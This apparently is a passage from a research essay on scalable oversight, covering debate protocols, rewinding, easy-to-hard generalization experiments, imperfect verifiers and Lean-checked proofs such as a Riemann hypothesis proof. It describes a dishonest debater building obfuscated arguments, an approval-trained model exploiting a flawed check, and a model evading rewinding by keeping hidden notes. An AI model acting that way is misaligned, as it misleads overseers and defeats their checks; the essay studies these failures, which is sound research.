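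Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that checking an AI's work usually includes steps such as asking a person whether a passage of a contract is correct. They model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The classical proofs do not carry over to computations that use an oracle, and no interactive proof can work for all such computations. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million oracle answers being right, a verifier has to check all million.

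### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover in a scheme called debate. Two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Each debater can break the other's argument into smaller claims and attack one of them, until the remaining claim is simple enough for the person to decide. Debate can handle every problem in PSPACE even when the computation uses an oracle, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

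Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number. The honest debater says that it has smaller factors, because a fast test shows that it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't always tell which to attack. If they could, they could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, in about a thousand steps.

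The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake they cannot locate. The judge then has two long arguments and the same complaint about each. Checking one step will rarely show the judge which argument is flawed, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. A judge might learn that proofs about primality tests are easy to examine and searches for factors are not, so failing to find a mistake is reassuring only for the proofs. They worried more about debates people had held on physics problems, such as the motion of a ball on a string. The dishonest debater would pick a plausible claim that had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong, argue that it implied their answer, and defend that claim in the same way. After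 many repetitions, they had either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to prove nearly anything. Honest arguments about the same problems could be just as long. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

This casts doubt on the hope that someone can always point out the flaw in a bad answer. An expert faced with what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to name the step that fails.

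### Refusing to trust fragile arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. If she named the right direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

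Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

The cost falls on honest provers whose arguments are delicate, because Bob can defeat them by doubting many subclaims slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that an honest argument be stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

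$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number ρ. For an argument that collapses when any one of its q subclaims is false, ρ is q. If the conclusion is whatever most studies of a drug support, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4. The honest prover must also know the answers to the subclaims. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects true conclusions along with false ones. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and corrected.

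The corrected result still has two practical limits. It guarantees that Bob can hold his own only on average over many questions, and the bound on his computation includes the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob either picks a random subclaim to pursue or objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If his objection is right, Alice loses.

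Suppose the conclusion is true only if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are lies, and checking one at random exposes a lie about a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 support it, a single lie could be enough, and Bob can win by objecting. His chance of success shrinks with every level of the argument. After five levels at ρ = 4, he needs on the order of a thousand attempts. If each claim rests on 99 others, reading every lowest-level claim would mean reading 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box.

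Debate still needs one debater who argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues remove this requirement for robust computations, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work of checking by having the overseer rewind the AI model, which is impossible with a person. The overseer saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the overseer does not rewind.

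In Guan and colleagues' main experiment, the oracle was a small image classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and was right 59.4 percent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on up to 67 million sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. A dishonest prover would have had to change about 31 percent of the answers to change the result, so each random check had about a 69 percent chance of missing the deception, and 76 checks had less than one chance in a trillion of all missing it. The verifier needed roughly that many checks whether there were 256 sets or 67 million. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated this majority just as well without a prover, by running the classifier on a random sample of the sets. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but they did not test that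 case.

All these protocols reduce V(d) by letting an overseer judge a few small claims instead of a whole argument, and all treat the overseer's verdict on each claim as the truth. Robustness protects against scattered mistakes, but not against the shared ones that Bowkis and colleagues fear. If reviewers overlook the same problem in most of the 99 papers, the majority is wrong, and a perfectly executed protocol will confirm its verdict.

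### Which rungs could be informative

Suppose a model is asked whether numbers are squares modulo larger and larger N, and answers without proof. Questions that are hard for every efficient method are hard for the model too. With a 617-digit N, the model guesses, the overseer guesses whether to believe it, and the experimenter learns at most whether the model admits that it doesn't know. Only questions that the model can solve and the overseer cannot resemble the situation that oversight research studies. For a person with a pencil and a model with a desktop computer, those might be questions where N has between about 20 and a little over 100 digits. Barnes and Christiano reach a similar limit for debate: if the honest debater's computing power is bounded, the judge can trust only conclusions that this much computing power could verify.

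The experimenter could get past this limit by giving the factors of N to the model but not to the overseer. The model would then answer correctly for N of any size. But its advantage would come from having the secret rather than from better reasoning, and once the overseer could only guess, a longer N would not change either party's accuracy.

A one-bit answer is also no more persuasive than the digits of a proposed factor. The Jacobi symbol partly makes up for this by giving the overseer a natural check that is sometimes wrong. Of the nine non-squares modulo 21 in the table, the check rejects six and accepts 5, 17 and 20, so its false-accept rate for the claim "this is a square" is one in three. The rate is practically the same for moduli of every size. Without the factors, an overseer has no known way to correct the error. A model trained for approval could exploit it by answering "square"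 whenever the symbol is +1, much as it could exploit the three-digit check on factors. But an overseer who knows that +1 means even odds of a square need not be misled.

Problems too hard for the model to solve could be informative in one kind of experiment, a test of debate itself. Two debaters can quickly establish that a large number is composite even when neither can factor it, so one of them can build an obfuscated argument that it is prime, with a false step that neither can find. An experimenter who chose the factors knows which step is false and can score how well each debate protocol handles the argument. The argument also has steps that a judge might find persuasive, which a bare answer lacks. But judges could do well simply by learning to distrust any argument that amounts to a search for factors, and that would not help them with the ball-on-a-string problem.

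## Experiments that train on easy problems and test on hard ones

Debate and related methods help an overseer judge hard answers. Another approach is to supervise a model only on problems that people can label reliably, and rely on what it learns to carry over to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Bowkis and colleagues list both approaches as ways to train AI systems for research that people can't judge unaided. To test easy-to-hard generalization, an experimenter leaves the answers to the hard problems out of the training.

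Experiments that train a model on easy problems and test it on hard ones can measure two things. Transfer of solving is how much the training improves the model's performance on hard problems. Transfer of judging is how well a model that has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones on easy problems can do so on hard ones. Most of the experiments measure solving, but oversight depends mainly on judging, because an overseer with a trustworthy judge would know which answers to accept even from a solver they didn't trust.

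### From school questions to college questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) reported an early, optimistic result in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty. Six reflect what people find hard, such as school grade, an expert's rating or the number of reasoning steps, and one reflects how easily models learn the answer. They then showed Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, eight or ten easy questions with answers and tested it only on hard ones.

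Their main measure compares three accuracies on the hard questions:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}}$$

"Easy" and "Hard" are the model's accuracies after seeing easy or hard examples, and "Untrained" is its accuracy with no examples. If the model gets 50 percent with no examples, 60 percent after hard ones and 58 percent after easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80 percent of the gap. Hase and colleagues found that easy examples recovered between 70 and 100 percent on all six human measures. Light training on 160 examples gave similar results on three of the four sets. Easy examples helped less as the difference in difficulty between them and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57 percent.

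They also found that easy examples can be better to train on when hard ones are badly labeled. In one test on the high-school and college questions, training on easy questions with 10 percent wrong labels beat training on hard questions with 20 percent wrong labels.

Ten examples are too few to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples instead draw out knowledge already in the model, and they could not rule out that its training data included some of the test questions. This kind of transfer would still help an overseer if a future model already contained the answers to hard questions and easy examples were enough to draw them out. But the measure leaves out absolute accuracy, so a model can recover the whole gap and still get most of the hard questions wrong. The experiment also covers only hard questions that people could label, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge.

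With a different definition of difficulty, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less hopeful conclusion. For each of six benchmarks, they collected the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models. They then estimated a difficulty β for every question and an ability θ for every model, using the formula

$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

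Researchers divided each benchmark into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, trained seven models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. On the difficulty scale, a model has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73 percent chance if the question is one unit easier.

Training on one bin of problems helped mainly on bins of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on the neighboring bins, but its performance had declined by the sixth. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

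The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compare training on easy questions with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no training. On the school science questions, which both teams used, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any bin. If hard questions don't help either, there is hardly a gap for easy ones to recover. Four of the six benchmarks also have fewer than 140 questions per bin, which gives a model little to learn from.

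Kordi and colleagues found that human difficulty is a poor predictor of model difficulty. The strongest correlation in their data was 0.56, and some were negative. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated transfer from easy to hard questions because many questions that are hard for people are easy for models. This is a fair criticism of a claim about how models learn, but human difficulty still matters for oversight because it determines which questions people can label reliably. The questions to worry about are hard for both people and models, and a model's success on questions that only people find hard is weak evidence of how it will perform on them.

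### Generated problems with a difficulty dial

Problems written by a program avoid some of these issues. The program can produce as many new problems and answers as the experimenter wants, and it defines difficulty by each problem's structure. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) generates word problems like this one: Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more than Isabella. John has 11 and Emily has 19. Lucy has as many more than Sam as Emily has more than John. How many does Sam have?

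The solution takes three steps: Lucy has 27 apples, Emily has 8 more than John, and so Sam has 19. The program builds a tree of such steps, computes the result of each, and prints only the starting facts and the question. The experimenter can make the tree deeper, with a longer chain of steps, or wider, with more starting facts. They can also require steps that combine two earlier results, as the last step above does.

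Opedal and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the trees grew. On one of their test sets, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the best reasoning models in early 2025, solved only 5 and 11 percent of the problems. Unlike Hase and colleagues, they found no consistent benefit from worked examples in the prompt, even when the examples were as complex as the test problems.

Training on such problems had a much larger effect. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained small models on MathGAP problems with one to five steps in a simple chain and tested them on problems with up to 18 steps. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model if its final answer is right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after training.

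| Model | 5 steps (in training) | 10 steps | 11 to 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 39 → 90 | 5 → 60 | 3 → 27 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 75 → 98 | 62 → 94 | 44 → 87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 66 → 80 | 33 → 53 | 20 → 28 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 98 → 98 | 83 → 88 | 69 → 75 |

After training on problems of at most five steps, the first Llama model solved 60 percent of ten-step problems, up from almost none. All four models still did worse on longer problems than on short ones, so none had learned a rule that it could apply reliably at any length.

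The team also trained the models to imitate worked solutions, but this transferred less well, and on some problem types it made the models worse at hard problems than before training. Kordi and colleagues trained their models only by imitation, so they might have seen better transfer with reinforcement learning. Mordig and colleagues also compared several orders for the training problems, including random and easy to hard, and the results were almost the same, with no order consistently better.

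Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested a broader set of generated problems, and their results suggest that learning to solve easier problems helps only narrowly with harder ones. They wrote 40 problem generators, each with its own measure of complexity. One asks for the second-largest prime factor of a number such as 519,439, which is 269 × 1,931, so the answer is 269. They trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning on problems below a complexity cutoff and tested them on problems above it. The training helped noticeably on problems of medium complexity and much less on the most complex ones. Gains were limited when a test problem required combining two skills the models had practised separately, and there was little or no gain when it required a new strategy.

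Models may fail to transfer even the same procedure to a new representation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports experiments that trained Qwen models on 802 planning problems up to a set complexity. Every training method except plain imitation helped on more complex problems of the same form, but transfer to a different representation of the same procedure was close to zero or negative. A research judgment surely differs more from a number puzzle than two representations of the same procedure differ from each other.

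### Factoring as something to learn

No published experiment appears to train a model on short factoring or hash puzzles and then test it on longer ones. In the closest study, Google DeepMind's *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues trained models to factor products of two random primes, without teaching them any number theory. These are planted instances, meaning each problem was built from a known answer, but each model was tested on numbers in the same size range as those it was trained on.

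The models start with every digit of the two factors hidden and repeatedly fill in and revise their guesses. With factors of up to 15 bits, a model found the right pair 88 percent of the time when it could revise 16,384 times. With 20-bit factors, another model found the right pair 8 percent of the time. Trial division always solves the 15-bit problems within 16,384 divisions.

Each extra bit in the factors roughly doubled the training a model needed to reach the same quality, which is about how fast the computation needed for brute force grows. Repeated primes also helped the models. The test numbers were new, but when the factors were short, each prime had appeared many thousands of times in other products during training.

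O'Donoghue and colleagues then trained a model with 12 billion parameters on factors of up to 34 bits. Its guesses alone solved none of 1,024 test problems. An algorithm that can complete a factor from its first half used the guesses to factor one of 15,523 numbers of 68 bits. That broke the record for a learned method, which *Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization* (2023) had set at 56 bits. But merely guessing pairs with about the right product would have produced 0.62 successes on average, so the result may be luck.

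The team concludes that such a model is virtually unable to generalize from k-bit problems to (k+1)-bit ones without far more data, because of the doubling and because changing one bit of a product changes its factors unpredictably. There is also a more general reason to expect this result. Anyone can make training examples by multiplying primes, so if a feasible amount of training on short examples taught a model to factor long numbers, making the examples and training the model would itself be a feasible way to factor them. If factoring numbers of a given length really is infeasible, then feasible training on shorter ones can give a model only a negligible ability to factor them.

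Whether judging transfers to longer numbers is just as predictable, because multiplication can check answers of any length. An experimenter who tested both solving and checking on long numbers would find that only checking transfers, and could have predicted both results from the standard assumptions of cryptography. This predictability seems a stronger objection to using long numbers than how easy the answers are to check.

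*Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes models that trained on Rubik's Cubes three turns from solved and could then solve some that were four or five turns from solved. A scrambled cube is in effect a planted instance, since reversing the scramble solves it. Unlike the factors of a long number, its solution has parts that a solver can learn on easier cubes, because one good turn reduces a four-turn problem to a three-turn one.

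*RLVE* (2025) requires its training problems to be designed so that anyone who can solve a harder level can also solve the easier ones. For example, someone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten. Partial hash puzzles also follow this rule, because an input that matches 21 chosen bits also matches the first 20. The rule puts the levels in order of difficulty, but it doesn't ensure that practice on one level helps with the next.

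Planted puzzles can also fail because the answer is well known. In *The Token Games* (2026), language models set each other puzzles that a computer can check. GPT-5.5 disguised the first block of the Bitcoin ledger as a hash puzzle with about four billion possible answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved it by recalling the number. An experimenter who used a well-known challenge instead of a new random one could mistake recall for skill.

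### Training a judge on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence about judging in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained an evaluator on only the easy problems to score each step of a solution. A solver, also trained only on easy problems, then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the evaluator helped choose among them.

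The best method was a weighted vote, in which each solution votes for its final answer and the evaluator's score sets the vote's weight. With this method and 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger of the two solvers got 52.5 percent of a 500-problem test right. Plain majority voting over 256 solutions scored 43 to 46 percent, depending on the training data. The evaluator's advantage was larger on hard problems than on easy ones, so Sun, Yu and colleagues concluded that evaluators transfer better than solvers.

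A test on programming problems gave a similar result. An evaluator trained only on introductory problems picked the program it rated highest out of 16 for each test problem. On interview-level problems, 10.7 percent of its picks were fully correct, compared with 6 percent when the solver wrote only its most likely program. On the 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three.

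Sun, Yu and colleagues also used the evaluator to train the solver by reinforcement learning, including on hard problems, without using the answers to those problems. This evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the reported percentages represent small numbers of problems. In one series, the solver solved 32 at first, 37 after training on easy problems, and 39 after training on all problems with the evaluator's scores. In another series, the numbers were 39, 40 and 42. With a different learning algorithm, adding the hard problems reduced the number solved from 42 to 28. The evaluator was good enough to help choose among finished solutions, but it is less clear that its scores on hard problems were good enough for training.

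The study also doesn't measure how often the evaluator is wrong. It assesses the evaluator by how much the final answers improve, which is sensible if the goal is a better solver, but an overseer would also want the false-accept rate on hard problems.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) measures this more directly, with language models as the judges. As problems got harder, the judges recognized fewer of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. The strength of the solver mattered more, since stronger solvers made mistakes that were harder to catch.

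If that pattern is general, making the problems harder won't by itself reproduce the situation that worries oversight researchers. The false-accept rate depends on which solver made the mistakes, so an experimenter would also have to use a stronger solver while keeping the judge the same. A low false-accept rate against a weak solver could therefore be misleading, even on very hard problems.

### When the solver can check its own answers

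An easy-to-hard experiment on problems with a cheap check has a further complication, because the solver can use the check too. Suppose a model gets a problem right once in a hundred tries. If it can recognize a right answer, it can keep trying and submit only the one that passes. With success probability p per try, its chance of finding a right answer in k tries is about

$$1 - e^{-pk}$$

as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes. After 300 tries at p = 1 percent, this is 95 percent. Someone who saw only the submitted answers might think that the model had nearly mastered the problem.

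An imperfect check is much less useful. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

If a check accepts 5 percent of wrong answers and the model is right 10 percent of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or 69 percent. If the model is right 1 percent of the time, the share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or 17 percent. With an exact check, it is 100 percent in both cases. More tries don't raise the share for a model that submits the first answer to pass, because right and wrong answers pass in the same proportion on every try.

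The table applies this to a model whose skill falls tenfold with each rung. In the last two columns, the model makes up to 1,000 tries and submits the first answer that passes.

| Right answers per try | One try | Exact check | Check with 5% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% right | practically 100% | 69% |
| 1% | 1% | practically 100% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% | 2% |

With the exact check, the model seems to do as well on the second rung as on the first, although it is ten times worse at the task there. The real judges in *Variation in Verification* would do worse than the last column suggests, because they also missed more right answers on harder problems. If the check in the middle row accepted only half of the right answers, the share of accepted answers that are right would fall from 17 to 9 percent. For 90 percent of accepted answers to be right, the false-accept rate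 would have to fall roughly tenfold each time the model got ten times worse, from about 1.2 percent on the first rung to 0.11 percent on the second.

Voting can make up for a weak check if the wrong answers differ from one another. In the middle row, 1,000 tries would produce about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones that pass. If the wrong answers are all different, the right one easily gets the most votes, which may be part of why weighted voting worked best for Sun, Yu and colleagues. But if most of the tries that go wrong make the same mistake, the wrong answer it leads to gets the most votes.

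A check can also produce transfer from easy problems to hard ones during training. A model can try problems one level above its own, train on the answers that pass the check, and then move up a level. If the check is exact, all of these answers are correct and people don't need to label any, but with the imperfect check in the middle row, 83 percent of them would be wrong.

In practice, the model has to be able to carry out the check. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests this with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. Checking a proposed solution means going through the statements one at a time. Yet a 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts improved on puzzles with two or three people but struggled on puzzles with six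 to eight. A smaller model often changed right answers into wrong ones while revising them. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with true labels. Sun, Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem in the leading models of 2025, which often found a right answer early and then abandoned it as they kept reasoning.

For tasks without an exact check, researchers have started to train models on the models' own judgments. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has a model compare pairs of answers and uses its judgments as rewards, on the theory that judging is easier than writing. The trained models beat their original versions in 54.6 percent of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and in 75.2 percent at 14 billion, which suggests larger models gain more from their own judgment. But a win rate depends on the judge, and fiction has no answer key that could show whether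 the judge and the writer miss the same flaws.

Jason Wei's law about easily checked tasks, described in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, generalizes from cases like these. Wei lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with the answer's quality, and answers can be ranked by quality. He adds that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four.

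Factoring also meets the first four conditions, but it fails the fifth because a product can be close to the target when the factors are not. Wei allows for such cases by averaging right-or-wrong verdicts over many problems. But in DeepMind's study, learning became twice as hard with each added bit while checking stayed trivial, so ease of training can't be strictly proportional to ease of checking, as Wei's law says it is. Wei's stronger prediction, that AI will solve every easily checked task, applies only to tasks that can be solved.

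Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key. A planted answer makes checking easier for the experimenter, but whether it also helps the model depends on the problem family. The answer to a MathGAP problem is a single number, and the only way to check it is to do the sums again. Quick self-checking therefore can't explain why the models in the table of word problems improved on long chains, so that result is better evidence of transfer than the same improvement on Rubik's Cubes would be. For families with a quick check, an experimenter can run every rung twice, once with the check available to the model and once with a single attempt and no check, and count only the second score as transfer of solving.

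## Machine-checked proofs: a valuable task with a cheap check

Few people care about the factors of a challenge number for their own sake, but mathematicians do care about proofs. Proofs can also be easy to check, which makes them the strongest counterexample to the claim that important work lacks reliable checkers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of code, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second without sleeping, yet by the next day mathematicians were confident that it was correct.

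### How Lean checks a proof

The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Suppose a proof needs the fact that 7 divides 210. Lean's library contains a theorem that if a divides b, then a divides b × c. The proof cites this theorem, substitutes 7, 21 and 10 for a, b and c, and supplies a proof that 7 divides 21. A program called the kernel then checks that the theorem gives the required fact for these numbers, and that the supplied proof establishes exactly what the theorem requires. If the supplied proof showed that 7 divides 28 instead, the kernel would reject the step. Every theorem that a proof cites has to pass the same check, down to a few axioms.

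The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. A reader doesn't have to follow the steps, only trust the kernel, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small component that every proof must pass through. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like the factors of a number, but producing one used to take a great deal of work. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

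Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of an independent checker. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that this took two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that his team had a fix an hour after the report. Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, is less reassured, and says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

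Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler used to build con-leche could still have bugs, so the team also made a version in a different programming language. Together, these checkers surely have a far lower false-accept rate than any human referee, though it is not exactly zero.

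### Certifying 17 million lines

The notice that certified the proof, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed earlier that month in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
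2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Checking the proof took a modest amount of machine time. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, equivalent to about three and a half hours on one thread. Another checker took 28 minutes on 80 threads. This is far more computation than the one multiplication that confirms a factorization, and it requires a computer with at least 50 gigabytes of memory, but a university department can afford it.

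*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check also covered the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a larger family of functions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all had accepted it after five hours. The group also posted an edition meant for reading, about four times as long as the compact one.

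Checking an ordinary written proof is less conclusive. On the day of Alpöge's release, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared online, also claiming to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours. But even if they had found none, nobody could have certified the draft as correct the next day.

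### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long. In ordinary notation it reads

$$\text{for every complex } s:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\;\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\;\; s\neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. A number theorist can compare this line with a textbook in a minute. They also have to know how Mathlib defines ζ. The best-known formula is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which converges only when the real part of s is above 1, and Mathlib gives a sum like this the value 0 when it doesn't converge. Someone who defined ζ by the sum alone would thus create countless false zeros, and the line above would be false. Mathlib's definition avoids this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the definition and the formal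 statement well before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit it.

A mistake in stating a theorem does little harm if it makes the statement false, because then nobody can prove it. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and no proof of it will compile.

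Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean, gives an example about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that arise in optics. When the system translated the formal statement back into ordinary language, the result seemed faithful to the original. But two of the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof was valid but established nothing about the zeros. The team now tests for this by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still compiles.

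The code may also prove less than the paper claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code in about 38 of those cases doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with working Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

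Definitions take longer to check when Mathlib doesn't contain them. The company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and stating this theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable for some errors, because if the definitions accidentally left out one of the groups, the classification would be false and unprovable. But if they let in something extra, the theorem would be weaker than intended and could still be proved.

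A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the argument in its paper. They also proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, though this doesn't mean that any particular text is difficult to translate. The mismatch matters to someone who plans to build on the paper's argument, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true.

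### Whether anyone understands it

In September 2026, two months before Alpöge's proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them was only ever a proxy for understanding. A person's solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until a student could learn them. An AI system can now produce a solution without new ideas or the work that makes them learnable. The medalists fear that a flood of "true/false" results could leave less room for new ideas to develop.

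Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that standards of understanding have changed before, and that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for one person to absorb. A group of mathematicians can study what an AI system produces, as they did with that proof.

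The Riemann proof gives some support to both sides. Alpöge released no readable paper, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But Rubinstein put a 164-page guide written with the help of AI models online within a day, and a 265-page version the day after. The longer version still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians are working on understanding the proof, but no program can check whether they have succeeded. An overseer who has to decide whether the same method would solve another problem needs that understanding, which the kernel's verdict doesn't provide.

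### Programs that meet an empty specification

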